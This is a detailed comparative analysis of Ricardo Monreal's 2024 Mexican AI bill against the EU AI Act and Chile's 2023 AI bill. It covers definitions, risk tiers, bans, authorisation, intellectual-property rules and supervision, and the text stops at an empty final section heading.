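# What Ricardo Monreal's AI bill for Mexico took from the EU AI Act

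## The bill and the laws it drew on

The Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence (*Ley Federal que Regula la Inteligencia Artificial*) was a bill that the politician Ricardo Monreal introduced in Mexico's Senate in early 2024. Mexico had no general law on AI at the time. The bill sorted AI systems by the harm they could do, banned the most dangerous, and required a public authority's permission to offer AI systems in the country. The European Union's AI Act, then in its last months of passage, is also organised around risk. A bill in Chile had borrowed from the European text a year earlier.

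Monreal was a senator for Morena, Mexico's governing party. He has since moved to the lower house, and in a press digest of 17 February the Cámara de Diputados (2026) described him as coordinator, or leader, of Morena's federal deputies. The digest covered a video, made with AI, in which Monreal argued that it was time to legislate on AI. By then he had already made new proposals on the subject.

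*Bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Mexico* (Athié Cervantes, Buerón Valenzuela and colleagues, 2024), a client note from the Mexican law firm Basham, sets out the main provisions. The bill had three classes of risk: unacceptable, high and low. Anyone offering an AI system in Mexico, even free of charge, would have needed prior authorisation from the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), an autonomous regulator that Mexico has since abolished. A National AI Commission of scientists would have advised the IFT. The law would have applied to providers abroad, with fines of up to 10% of an offender's annual income.

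### Filing and fate

Sources disagree about when Monreal filed the bill. Athié Cervantes and colleagues give 27 February 2024. Digital Policy Alert's online tracker of technology regulation gives 28 February in its entry *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence, including AI authority governance*. In *Mexico*, a guide to the country's AI law by the firm Galicia Abogados, García Giorgana, Careaga and colleagues (2024) give 2 April.

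The April date cannot mark the bill's first appearance, because Basham's lawyers were describing its contents to clients on 5 March. It may mark a later formal step. *Regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el mundo*, a first-person column published in Plaza de Armas in the weeks after the European Parliament's vote of 13 March, hints at this. Its writer, probably Monreal (the attribution is unconfirmed), says he has made a proposed Mexican AI law public and invites comments to improve it. A legislator might write that way about a draft not yet tabled, but also about a bill already before the Senate. Late February is the safer date for the introduction, and the one-day gap between the two February dates does not affect what follows.

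Congress never debated the bill. García Giorgana and colleagues attribute this to the 2024 presidential election, which dominated the political calendar that spring. A new Congress was due to sit from 1 September. Digital Policy Alert still lists the bill as "under deliberation", but there is no sign that any deliberation took place.

Many other AI bills also failed to become law. García Giorgana and colleagues counted more than 35, most of them on side issues such as AI-related crimes, and treated Monreal's as the only one about AI as such. That is a little too strong, since *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a comparison sheet from the Mexican consultancy Boutique Asuntos Públicos, lists several failed rivals from the 2021–2024 legislature. One would have set up a Mexican council on the ethics of AI and robotics, another an autonomous agency to run national AI policy, and a third,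 by Senator Gustavo Madero, would have prohibited harmful and discriminatory uses. Monreal's bill differed from these in its European-looking system of risk classes.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in all EU member states. It starts from the idea that the same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Software that finds patterns in data can filter spam, and it can also help decide who gets a job or a loan. A single set of duties for all AI would be too heavy for the spam filter or too light for the hiring tool. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted both to promote AI and to deal with the risks of particular uses, an aim that Presno Linera (2023), in *La propuesta de «Ley de Inteligencia Artificial» europea*, traces to a Commission white paper of February 2020. The Act therefore takes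 a risk-based approach, in which the duties grow with the harm a use could do.

People usually explain the result as four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses. They include manipulating people's behaviour in harmful ways, "social scoring" (rating people by their conduct and then treating them worse for it) and, with exceptions for the police, identifying people at a distance in real time by their faces or other bodily traits.
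- **High risk.** These uses are legal if the system meets a list of requirements. Examples are AI in critical infrastructure and in recruitment. Before sale the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets the requirements, often by the provider's own checks.
- **Limited risk.** Here the duty is mainly transparency. People should know that they are talking to a chatbot, or that a realistic video is artificial.
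- **Minimal risk.** Everything else, spam filters included, carries no special duties under the tier system.

The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. These models are hard to classify by use because the same model can draft a poem or screen a job application. The Act therefore places duties on the model's developer, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data, and adds stricter duties for the most powerful models.

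These rules were a late addition. Presno Linera points out that the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not mention foundation models, a term then just coming into use. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added a definition of a foundation model to its version of the text, describing it as a model trained on a large volume of data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A bill copied from the 2021 proposal would therefore have contained nothing about the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

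### Two timelines

An EU law of this kind starts as a Commission proposal. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide what changes they want, then negotiate a common text and formally approve it. This process took more than three years for the AI Act, and both Latin American bills were introduced before it was complete.

| Date | European Union | Chile and Mexico |
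|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council publishes its position | |
| April 2023 | | Chilean deputies file their AI bill |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its amendments | |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political agreement | |
| 27 or 28 February 2024 | | Monreal's bill appears in the Senate |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act, 523 votes to 46 | |
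| 2 April 2024 | | Filing date according to Galicia Abogados |
| May 2024 | Council gives final approval | |
| June 2024 | | Mexico elects a president and Congress |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the Act | |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force, to apply in stages | |

Monreal introduced his bill about eleven weeks after the political agreement and two weeks before the Parliament's vote. The text it followed was nearly certain to become law but was not law yet. He also had several European texts to choose from, and they differed in important ways. The Council had narrowed the definition of AI, the Parliament had rewritten it, and both had lengthened the list of bans.

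The column in Plaza de Armas, if Monreal wrote it, shows his close interest in this process. Its writer goes through the European steps from 2021 onwards and says that reviewing them precisely is vitally important for countries preparing their own rules, including Mexico. The writer also concedes that the European law is imperfect. But the column came out after the bill, which appeared in February, so it is weak evidence of what Monreal's staff consulted when they drafted the bill.

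### The Chilean bill

The EU regulation's influence is much clearer in Chile, where the deputy Tomás Lagomarsino and fellow signatories filed bill no. 15869-19 in the Chamber of Deputies. In the second recital of Lagomarsino Guzmán's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2023), they stated that the bill takes the European regulation as its base. They also wrote that the EU had adopted the regulation through its Parliament in 2021, but that year the Commission had only proposed it. The error identifies the version they were reading as the Commission's 2021 proposal.

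The Chilean bill's wording confirms that it drew on the European Commission's 2021 proposal. That proposal, as Presno Linera quotes it, defined AI as software developed with one or more of the techniques listed in an annex and able to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Chilean drafters kept the first half of this definition, moved the annex's list of techniques (machine learning, logic-based methods, statistics) into it, and left out the part about outputs. The Commission had promised a single definition of AI that could stand the test of time, and the Chilean drafters made the same promise in their recitals, in nearly the same Spanish.

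Some of the borrowing looks hasty. The bill's stated aims include regulating civil liability, intellectual property, and the use of AI in criminal, educational, cultural and audiovisual matters. These are the same subjects covered by the resolutions on AI that the European Parliament passed in 2020 and 2021. But the fifteen articles that follow contain no rules on civil liability or on who owns what an AI system produces.

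The Chilean deputies added a proposal of their own for a National AI Commission inside the science ministry, whose approval every developer, provider and user would need in advance. The EU has no such general licence. Both the commission's name and the idea of prior authorisation reappeared in Mexico ten months later.

### Which text did Monreal use?

Athié Cervantes and colleagues judged the Mexican bill "greatly inspired by the EU and Chile proposals". García Giorgana and colleagues called it a shorter version of the European regulation and did not mention Chile, and *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* likewise compares the bill's risk-based framework only to Europe's. These opinions carry some weight because they come from people who had read the bill, but none of them explains how it was reached. The best direct evidence would be the explanatory statement, in which a Mexican legislator gives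 the reasons for a bill, but the commentaries do not quote it. The comparison between the Monreal bill and the EU AI Act therefore rests on short published summaries.

If a feature of the Monreal bill appears in the European text but not in the Chilean one, Monreal's drafters probably had the European text or a good account of it. This is a rough test, but at least three features meet it. The first is the law's reach abroad. According to Athié Cervantes and colleagues, the bill covered foreign providers if the information their systems generated was used in Mexico. The Commission's 2021 proposal had a similar rule for systems whose output is used in the EU, but the Chilean bill has no such rule for output that reaches Chile. The second is the fine, which the Monreal bill set as a share of income, much as the EU uses a share of turnover, while the Chilean bill set it as a fixed sum.

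The third is the lowest class of risk. The Chilean bill names only unacceptable and high risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including prohibition of goods and services* reports that the Mexican bill also had a class called "low or minimal". The Commission's explanatory memorandum of 2021 used the same words and divided uses of AI into the same three groups. This suggests but doesn't prove that the Mexican bill drew on the original proposal rather than the text agreed in December 2023. Commentators had been repeating the Commission's phrase for almost three years, and Monreal's staff could have picked it up from any of them.

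Two features of Monreal's bill, the National AI Commission and the general requirement of prior authorisation, are in the Chilean bill but not in the EU AI Act. These matches make Basham's mention of Chile believable but don't prove it right. "National commission" is an ordinary name for a public body in Latin America, and a telecommunications regulator like the IFT already worked by granting permissions, so Mexican drafters could have arrived at an authorisation scheme on their own.

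The bill's definition of AI systems seems to come from neither place. As quoted by García Giorgana and colleagues, it covers systems that use information technology to create computer programs capable of calculations, operations, research or reasoning "comparable to those performed by the human mind". They find this very similar to the European definition, but it is hard to see why. The Commission in 2021 defined AI by the techniques used to build it, and the Parliament in 2023 by a system's autonomy and its effects on its surroundings. Neither compared AI to the human mind. The Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary entry for *inteligencia artificial* is a much closer match, because it describes creating computer programs that carry out operations comparable to those of the human mind.

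## Risk tiers, high-risk uses and transparency duties compared

### What counts as AI

The EU AI Act, as published in July 2024, defines an AI system in Article 3(1) as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The word "infers" limits the definition most. Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The Monreal bill instead compared a program's work with that of the human mind.

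A payroll program shows the difference between the two definitions. It multiplies hours by wages and deducts tax according to rules that a programmer wrote, so it infers nothing and falls outside the Act. But a clerk could do the same sums, so on a literal reading the Monreal bill would have covered the program. A bank's fraud detector has learned from millions of past payments which new ones look suspicious, so it clearly infers, and the Act covers it. Whether its work is "comparable" to a human mind's, as the bill required, is open to argument. A bank that wanted to avoid the law would have argued that it isn't, since nobody could sift that many payments. A large language model would probably have fallen under both laws.

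The two definitions are similar in that neither names any techniques. *Reglamento de la UE en materia de inteligencia artificial (Ley de IA)* (2025) notes that the EU's legislators removed methods and techniques from the EU definition. That one similarity is weak support for García Giorgana and colleagues' view that the two definitions are very similar.

The same guide by García Giorgana and colleagues includes a definition much closer to the European wording. It comes from the National Agenda for Artificial Intelligence that Senator Alejandra Lagunes presented in May 2024, which took its definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Like the Act, the OECD defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and much of the remaining wording is the same. Monreal's definition has more in common with Mexico's 2018 National Digital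 Strategy, which described AI as technology that lets machines do complex tasks normally requiring human intelligence. This is a reasonable way to explain AI to a newcomer, but a regulator needs a more exact definition to decide whether the law covers a particular product.

### Unacceptable risk

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Monreal bill placed a system in the banned tier if it could cause people severe physical or psychological harm, or if it used biometric identification, such as face recognition, without consent. The bill would have prohibited the sale, distribution and use of such systems.

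Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains eight bans, each on a particular practice. Besides harmful manipulation, social scoring and real-time identification by the police, it bans:

- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in harmful ways;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone;
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
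- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to deduce such things as a person's race, religion or sexual orientation.

A company can check its product against this list. Under the Monreal bill, it would have had to work out whether the product was "capable" of severe harm. Many useful products are, including surgical robots and self-driving cars, which can kill people. The EU generally permits such systems and regulates their safety. Read literally, the Mexican bill would have banned them, though its drafters are very unlikely to have intended that.

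The tracker's summary may have merged two narrow bans into a single broad one. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, "physical or psychological harm" was a condition of two bans, one on subliminal manipulation and the other on exploiting vulnerable groups. Diario Constitucional's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica* (2024), which reproduces the full text of the Chilean bill, includes both bans with the same condition. The final Act refers to "significant harm" instead. If Monreal's drafters also copied both bans, the phrase "physical or psychological harm" would be another small sign that they worked from the 2021 proposal or from Chile's adaptation of it.

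The bill's rule on consent has no model in either text. The EU bans police from using real-time identification in public places, whether or not people consent. Police may still use it to search for a missing person or try to prevent a terrorist attack, for example, if a court or independent authority permits it. A shop that scans its customers' faces is outside this ban, although the Act treats remote identification as high risk and EU data protection law restricts it severely. The Monreal bill would have banned the shop's system unless the customers agreed. It would apparently have banned the police system too, because fugitives would not consent.

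No published summary of the bill mentions an exception for the police, but the column in Plaza de Armas highlights the European exception that lets the state identify people with a court's permission. If Monreal wrote the column, he knew about that exception within weeks of introducing the bill, and the bill may have contained a similar one.

### High risk

A system can be high risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. In an explainer, the Parlamento Europeo (the European Parliament) gives the first as AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as toys, aircraft and cars. Article 6 limits this route to AI that is itself such a product or a safety component of one, and only where the product needs an outside assessment. The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

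1. biometrics;
2. critical infrastructure;
3. education and training;
4. employment;
5. essential services, including credit and public benefits;
6. law enforcement;
7. migration and border control;
8. courts and elections.

The annex covers only particular uses within each of these areas, so a program that marks exams is high risk but one that translates a school's newsletter is not.

The published accounts of the Monreal bill contain no list of high-risk uses equivalent to the EU AI Act's. The fullest account of the bill's duties is FairNow's *Overview* (2024), a web page by a company that sells software for complying with AI laws, and even this gives no criteria for deciding which systems are high risk. The bill may have had a list that the summaries left out. If it had none, businesses would have needed the regulator to tell them whether a hiring tool or a credit score was high risk.

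A short bill could include a list of high-risk uses. Chile's bill names eleven, including managing water and electricity supplies, deciding school admissions, hiring, credit scoring and dispatching ambulances. Most of these come from the Commission's annex, but the Chilean bill has no separate route for products such as toys and cars.

The Chilean deputies also changed part of what they borrowed. Their bill treated any unlisted system as high risk if the danger it posed was as severe and as likely as that of the listed uses. The Commission's proposal used this test to add new uses to the annex, and a provider could rely on the list until the Commission added to it. Under the Chilean bill the test applied directly, so no provider could be sure that an unlisted system was exempt from the stricter rules. Monreal's drafters might have copied the list, the catch-all test or both, given the other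 features the two bills share, but no published account confirms it.

According to FairNow, the Monreal bill required developers of high-risk systems to carry out a thorough assessment, ensure human oversight and obtain the IFT's approval before launch. Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act cover assessment and oversight in much more detail. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system, and repeat this work throughout the system's life as new information comes in. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand what it is doing, disregard its output and stop it. These details matter because having an employee approve hundreds of automated decisions an hour involves a person in the process but provides hardly any oversight.

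The other European requirements concern data quality and possible bias in the data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for use, and accuracy and cybersecurity. FairNow mentions none of these. Digital Policy Alert has two further entries on the bill, *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including design requirement* and *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including testing requirement*, so the bill probably had at least some rules on how to build and test a system, though their content is unclear. The Chilean bill fits most of the European requirements into nine brief items, including a button for switching the system off, so a shorter law could still have covered most of them.

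### Low risk and telling users

The Monreal bill's "low or minimal" tier combined the EU's two lower levels, so it would have covered both chatbots and spam filters. FairNow reports that these systems would have had to meet basic monitoring and transparency standards, and describes monitoring as a duty of every provider.

The Mexican bill was stricter here than the EU AI Act, whose Article 72 requires providers to monitor only high-risk systems after sale. For minimal-risk systems, the Act has little beyond voluntary codes of conduct and a general duty on companies to see that their staff understand AI. By merging the two lower levels, the Mexican bill extended duties to software that the EU had deliberately left alone. The cost might have been small for a large company, but a two-person firm selling a spell-checker would also have needed some kind of monitoring system, and it is hard to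 see what harm this would have prevented.

The Act and the Monreal bill have similar rules for chatbots. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Monreal bill required providers to tell users about their interaction with AI. FairNow mentions no exception for obvious cases in the bill.

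Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake (a realistic but false image, recording or video) must disclose that it is artificial. The Chilean bill has a similar rule on deepfakes. The summaries of Monreal's bill mention no such general rule, only labelling related to the registration of intellectual property. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that tracks Mexican AI law, lists two pending March 2026 bills from other legislators, one on labelling AI-generated content and one on telling consumers when they are interacting with AI.

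### Intellectual property

The Monreal bill went beyond both of its likely models by requiring people to label AI-generated content clearly when they registered it for intellectual-property protection, and by requiring developers to get rights holders' consent before training AI on their material.

The EU AI Act has no rule about registration. Its labels are meant to keep audiences from being deceived, and they apply whether or not anyone claims ownership of the work. The Plaza de Armas column instead described the European warnings on AI-generated content as a way to protect copyright. If Monreal wrote it, a misunderstanding of the European rule could explain why his bill treated labelling as a matter of intellectual property. But the idea could also have come from elsewhere, since concern about AI and copyright was common in 2024.

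The labelling rule would also have fitted awkwardly with Mexican law. SCJN (2025), a Mexican Supreme Court document, describes how Gerald García Báez tried to register a work called "Avatar Virtual: Gerald García Báez". The copyright office, INDAUTOR, rejected the application because the content was artificially generated and only human creations can be registered. ECIJA's *Regulating artificial intelligence*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. INDAUTOR would therefore have had to reject any work labelled as entirely AI-made. The rule would have been more useful for mixed works, such as a novel with AI-generated illustrations, where the office needs to know which part a person created. Patents have a similar limit, as García Giorgana and colleagues explain that Mexican law recognises only people as inventors.

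The consent rule would have had larger effects. EU law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved this use. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. The European Parliament called for detailed summaries of copyrighted training data in June 2023 (Casadomo, 2023), so the idea was already available to Monreal's drafters.

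In the EU, a developer may generally train on pictures that a photographer has put online unless the photographer has opted out. Under the Monreal bill, the developer would have had to ask permission first. This would have given artists much more control, but a developer training on billions of web pages cannot identify every rights holder, let alone get an answer from each. Galicia Abogados' *Reforma LFT y Derecho de Autor en materia de IA*, a note on a 2026 reform of Mexican labour and copyright law, makes this objection to strict consent requirements in general. The objection is strong, at least without collective licensing, in which one organisation grants permission for many authors.

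Still, the bill addressed a gap in Mexican law. In the García Báez case, the Supreme Court observed that no Mexican instrument settles the use of protected works as training data, according to Riviera Maya News' *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Congress has since adopted a narrower consent rule in amendments of May 2026, which Morrison Foerster reports require prior written agreement for certain uses of AI to clone a performer's voice or image. A film studio can ask an actor for permission much more easily than a model developer can ask everyone whose work is online.

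### What the bill left out

García Giorgana and colleagues called the Monreal bill a shorter version of the European regulation, focused on levels of threat. The bill was probably shorter, since the EU AI Act has 113 articles and thirteen annexes, but it may not have kept the Act's main contents. Several important parts of the Act are missing from every published account of the bill. Some may still have been in the bill's text, because a law firm's one-page note leaves things out. A missing rule is more likely to have been absent from the bill itself if it would have interested the firms' clients.

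Rules for general-purpose AI models are the largest of these. Apart from the consent rule on training, the summaries mention no duties specific to developers of models rather than finished systems. This is consistent with the bill being based on the 2021 proposal. Without such rules, it would have been unclear which tier a model with many uses belonged to.

The summaries also mention no exemptions. Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system in one of the eight areas is not high risk if it poses no significant risk. A program that converts CVs into a standard format could qualify, for instance, because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research, purely personal use and, with important limits, free and open-source software. Casadomo listed research and open-source components among the exceptions that the Parliament wanted in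 2023. The Monreal bill seems to have taken the opposite approach, because Athié Cervantes and colleagues say that even systems offered free of charge needed authorisation. A student who put a free AI program online could therefore have needed authorisation, just like a company selling one.

Another gap concerns deployers, the Act's term for organisations and people who use AI systems in their work. A hospital or employer that buys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to supervise it. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using it. *Reglamento europeo de IA* (García Mexía, Artigas and colleagues, 2024), a special issue of a Spanish law journal, devotes about fifty pages to users' obligations alone. FairNow states that the Monreal bill also applied to users, but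 the specific duties FairNow describes fall on developers and providers. If that account is accurate, the bill did little to address an employer's misuse of a well-made hiring tool.

People affected by such a tool may also have had less protection under the Mexican bill. The EU AI Act lets them complain to an authority and, for many high-risk decisions, obtain an explanation from the deployer. No summary of the Mexican bill mentions either right.

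### Four examples

The table applies the EU AI Act and the Monreal bill to four ordinary cases. The results for the bill rely on the published summaries, and the table marks the results that the summaries leave unclear.

| Example | EU AI Act | Monreal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | **Unclear.** Banned if it could cause severe psychological harm |
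| CV screening | High risk | **Unclear.** Probably high risk |
| Customer chatbot | Allowed, but customers must know it is AI unless this is obvious | Probably low risk, with duties to inform users and monitor the system |
| Spam filter | Minimal risk, with no specific duties | **Unclear** whether it counts as AI. If so, low risk with monitoring and transparency duties |

The most surprising result is that the two grounds Digital Policy Alert reports would not reliably have covered social scoring, one of the best-known European bans. If a city gave residents points for good behaviour and moved those with low scores down the waiting list for housing, that would be unfair and the EU would ban it, but it would not obviously cause "severe physical or psychological harm". The Chilean bill banned social scoring by public authorities, and Monreal's bill may have done the same.

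A Mexican bill based on either the European Parliament's 2023 text or the Chilean bill would probably have classed CV screening as high risk. The Parliament's text already treated certain uses in employment as high risk, as ORCG's *Gestión de riesgos de la IA en España* (2023) explains, and the Chilean bill lists hiring by name. In the EU, a tool that ranks applicants by profiling them cannot use the exemption for minor tasks, because Article 6(3) always treats profiling as high risk.

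A chatbot that only answered customers' questions would have been subject to similar transparency rules under Monreal's bill and the EU AI Act. A chatbot that decided whether someone could get a loan would be high risk under the EU Act, and its provider would still have to make clear that it was AI.

The bill's definition also causes a problem with the spam filter. A human secretary sorts unwanted letters from wanted ones, so a regulator could have found the filter's work comparable to a human mind's. Its provider would then have had to monitor it and tell users they were interacting with AI, although most people interact with a spam filter only when they look for a missing email.

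## Who would approve, supervise and fine

### Permission before launch

The Monreal bill and the EU AI Act differ most in what a company must do before it offers an AI system. In the EU, the company usually checks its own product, if the law requires a check, and then puts it on the market. The Monreal bill would have required the company to get authorisation from the IFT first.

Sources disagree about which AI systems needed authorisation. Athié Cervantes and colleagues wrote that nobody could offer an AI system in Mexico without it, even free of charge. FairNow mentions approval only for high-risk systems. A free translation app, for example, could have launched without waiting for authorisation only if FairNow's account is right.

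Two shorter accounts fit Basham's reading better. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists regulatory approval before deployment as a general feature of the bill, and the title of Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including authorisation requirement for AI systems* does not limit the requirement to high-risk systems either. Both are weak evidence, because a one-line summary can easily omit a qualification. By contrast, Nemko Digital's *Mexico’s Federal AI Law*, a page from another compliance vendor, ties authorisation to high-risk systems, but it gives the law a slightly different Spanish title and may describe a different bill.

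Basham's note is the best evidence available. Its lawyers wrote within about a week of the filing, and their clients would have wanted to know at once if most products were exempt. FairNow seems to have relied partly on second-hand accounts, since it attributes the 10% fine to "some reports". The two may also be describing the same procedure. In the Chilean bill, every system needed approval, but only high-risk systems had to meet a list of requirements to get it. If the Mexican bill worked the same way, a hurried reader could have concluded that only high-risk systems needed approval. It is therefore more likely that the bill required approval for every system, but the published accounts don't settle it.

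Monreal's bill includes free systems. The EU AI Act also covers systems that a business supplies without charge, and the Chilean bill defines a provider as anyone who seeks to sell or distribute a system, paid or free. The Mexican provision could have come from either text.

### How the EU checks high-risk systems

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Valencia, says the EU's risk model is meant to regulate only the most dangerous AI. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before launch, while a spam filter or translation app needs no assessment. Article 43 of the Act specifies who carries out the conformity assessment.

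For seven of the eight areas on the Act's high-risk list, including employment, education and credit, the provider assesses its own product. It checks that its quality-management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product) meets the Act's requirements. It also checks the technical documentation against the rules for high-risk systems and confirms that it developed the product as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and in most cases enters the system in an EU database. No official has to read the documentation before launch, although an authority can demand it afterwards.

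Biometrics is the exception, because a provider of face-recognition software can assess itself only if it has fully applied the relevant European technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to examine products. AI in medical devices, machinery and similar products goes through the assessment that the product's own safety law requires, which often involves a notified body too. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for systems on the high-risk list and five for AI in regulated products. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial change.

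Under self-assessment, a careless or dishonest provider can sign the declaration for a system that doesn't comply, and the authorities may find out only after it has rejected thousands of job applicants. Prior authorisation could catch such a system earlier. The burden of prior authorisation depends mainly on how many harmless systems the regulator must examine along with the dangerous ones, so the disagreement between Basham and FairNow matters a great deal.

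### The Chilean procedure

The Chilean bill, which its sponsors based on the EU proposal, replaced self-assessment with a licence. *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* sets out the procedure in Articles 5 to 13:

1. Before developing, selling, distributing or using an AI system in Chile, the developer, provider or user applies to the National AI Commission and hands over all the technical documentation.
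2. The commission assesses the risk. It may test the system by feeding it data and putting it in particular situations.
3. Within 60 calendar days the commission approves the application, rejects it or sends comments. The applicant has 30 days to answer the comments, and the commission has another 30 to decide.
4. The commission refuses any system whose risk is unacceptable. For a high-risk system it first demands proof of nine things, such as a risk-management plan, automatic logs and human supervision.
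5. A successful applicant receives a certificate valid for five years. Renewal requires a new authorisation process, and so does any substantial change to the system.
6. After a serious incident or a malfunction, the commission suspends the system for everyone and has 15 days to decide whether to withdraw the authorisation.

The commission would also have kept a public register of applications, decisions and incidents.

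The science minister would have chaired the seven-member commission, and Congress's science committees and the university rectors would have recommended the other six members, all unpaid. The bill defined a user as any person or organisation that uses an AI system, so on a literal reading everyone in Chile who wanted to try ChatGPT needed the commission's permission. Handling those requests would have been an enormous job for seven people. The suspension rule was also too broad, because a provider that reported an ordinary bug would have triggered a suspension for all its customers. This gave providers a strong reason not to report bugs.

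It is hard to say how much the Mexican bill took from the Chilean scheme beyond the commission's name and the general idea of a licence. The Chilean commission decided applications itself, while the Mexican one only advised the IFT. No published account of the Mexican bill mentions the details that would point most clearly to copying, such as a 60-day deadline or a five-year certificate.

The IFT's existing work was a more immediate model than the Chilean bill. The IFT already certified telephones and other telecommunications equipment before they could connect to a network, and companies needed its permission to provide many telecommunications services. The Chilean bill may have supplied the general idea, but it doesn't explain why Monreal's bill gave the decisions to a telecommunications regulator.

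### A CV-screening tool from abroad

Suppose a small Canadian company runs a free website that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and an employer starts using it to fill vacancies.

If the employer is in Madrid, the EU AI Act applies. The European Commission explains in a question-and-answer page on the regulation that the rules cover public and private bodies outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or its use affects people there, and it gives the developer of a CV-screening tool as an example of a provider with duties. Because recruitment is on the high-risk list, the Canadian company must carry out its own conformity assessment and appoint an EU representative for the authorities to contact before launching, but it does not need anyone's approval to launch.

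If the employer is in Santiago, the Chilean bill would have required two applications, one from the company as a provider and one from the employer as a user. Because hiring is on the bill's high-risk list, the commission would have required the nine items before approving the tool. With one round of comments, the decision could have taken 120 days. If 500 Chilean employers wanted to use the same website, the bill's wording would have required each of them to apply.

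If the employer is in Mexico City, the Canadian company would almost certainly have needed the IFT's approval, even though it is based abroad and does not charge for the system. According to Basham, every system needed approval. According to FairNow, this one did if the bill classed recruitment as high risk, which it probably did. The published accounts do not specify how long the IFT had to decide or what documents it could demand. It is also unclear whether the employer needed its own approval, although Digital Policy Alert places the authorisation duty on developers or providers.

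Now suppose a recruitment agency in Toronto uses the website and sends only a shortlist to a client in Mexico. The Monreal bill would have covered the Canadian company even if it had never offered the tool to anyone in Mexico, because the bill, like the EU AI Act, also covered foreign systems whose output was used in the country. The company may not have needed authorisation, though, because Basham describes that as a condition for offering a system in Mexico.

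Enforcing any of this would have been difficult. García Giorgana and colleagues expect most AI developers to be outside Mexico, and point out that even serving legal papers on them takes international cooperation. The EU partly addresses this problem with a duty to appoint a local representative, but no summary of the Monreal bill mentions one.

### One regulator or many

The Monreal bill gave almost every role to the IFT, the telecommunications regulator, which would have authorised systems, supervised providers and punished violations. García Giorgana and colleagues report that people saw the IFT as the natural regulator for AI because of its technical knowledge. That argument is fair but limited, because the IFT knew about radio spectrum and networks, while hiring and diagnostic tools raise questions about discrimination and medicine.

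The National AI Commission was presumably meant to fill some of these gaps with scientists' advice. Its nearest equivalent in the EU is a scientific panel of independent experts, which is a minor part of a much larger structure:

- The AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models.
- The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states and helps them apply the Act consistently.
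- National market surveillance authorities inspect systems on sale, order dangerous ones off the market and impose fines.
- Notified bodies examine the systems that need an outside assessment, and other national authorities designate and monitor them.

Spain, for example, has created a dedicated agency, AESIA. Its introductory guide, *Guía introductoria al Reglamento de IA*, has an annex devoted to conformity assessment and market surveillance authorities. Where AI is part of a medical device or a bank's lending, the EU generally leaves supervision to the authorities already responsible for that product or sector.

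Mexico didn't need an equivalent of the AI Board, which exists because the EU has 27 member states. But the EU also separates the people who examine a product from the authority that later polices it. The IFT would have done both, so withdrawing a dangerous system would often have meant admitting that its own approval had been a mistake.

The IFT would also have settled copyright disputes, a role with no parallel in the EU AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Federal Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence including copyright protection regulation* reports that the bill's consent rule, Article 21, covered systems using large language models trained on other people's data. Under Article 22, if the two sides did not agree within 90 days, the developer or provider could ask the IFT to mediate and decide. The IFT had 120 days to do so, taking account of international best practice.

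This makes the consent rule look less strict, because a novelist's refusal might not have been final if the IFT could impose terms. It also shows that the drafters had thought about the technology behind ChatGPT, at least where copyright was concerned, which they could not have taken from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The choice of the IFT is odd, however, because Mexico already had a copyright office. Under Senator Madero's rival bill, that office would have supervised violations, according to *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*.

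### Standards, sandboxes and time to prepare

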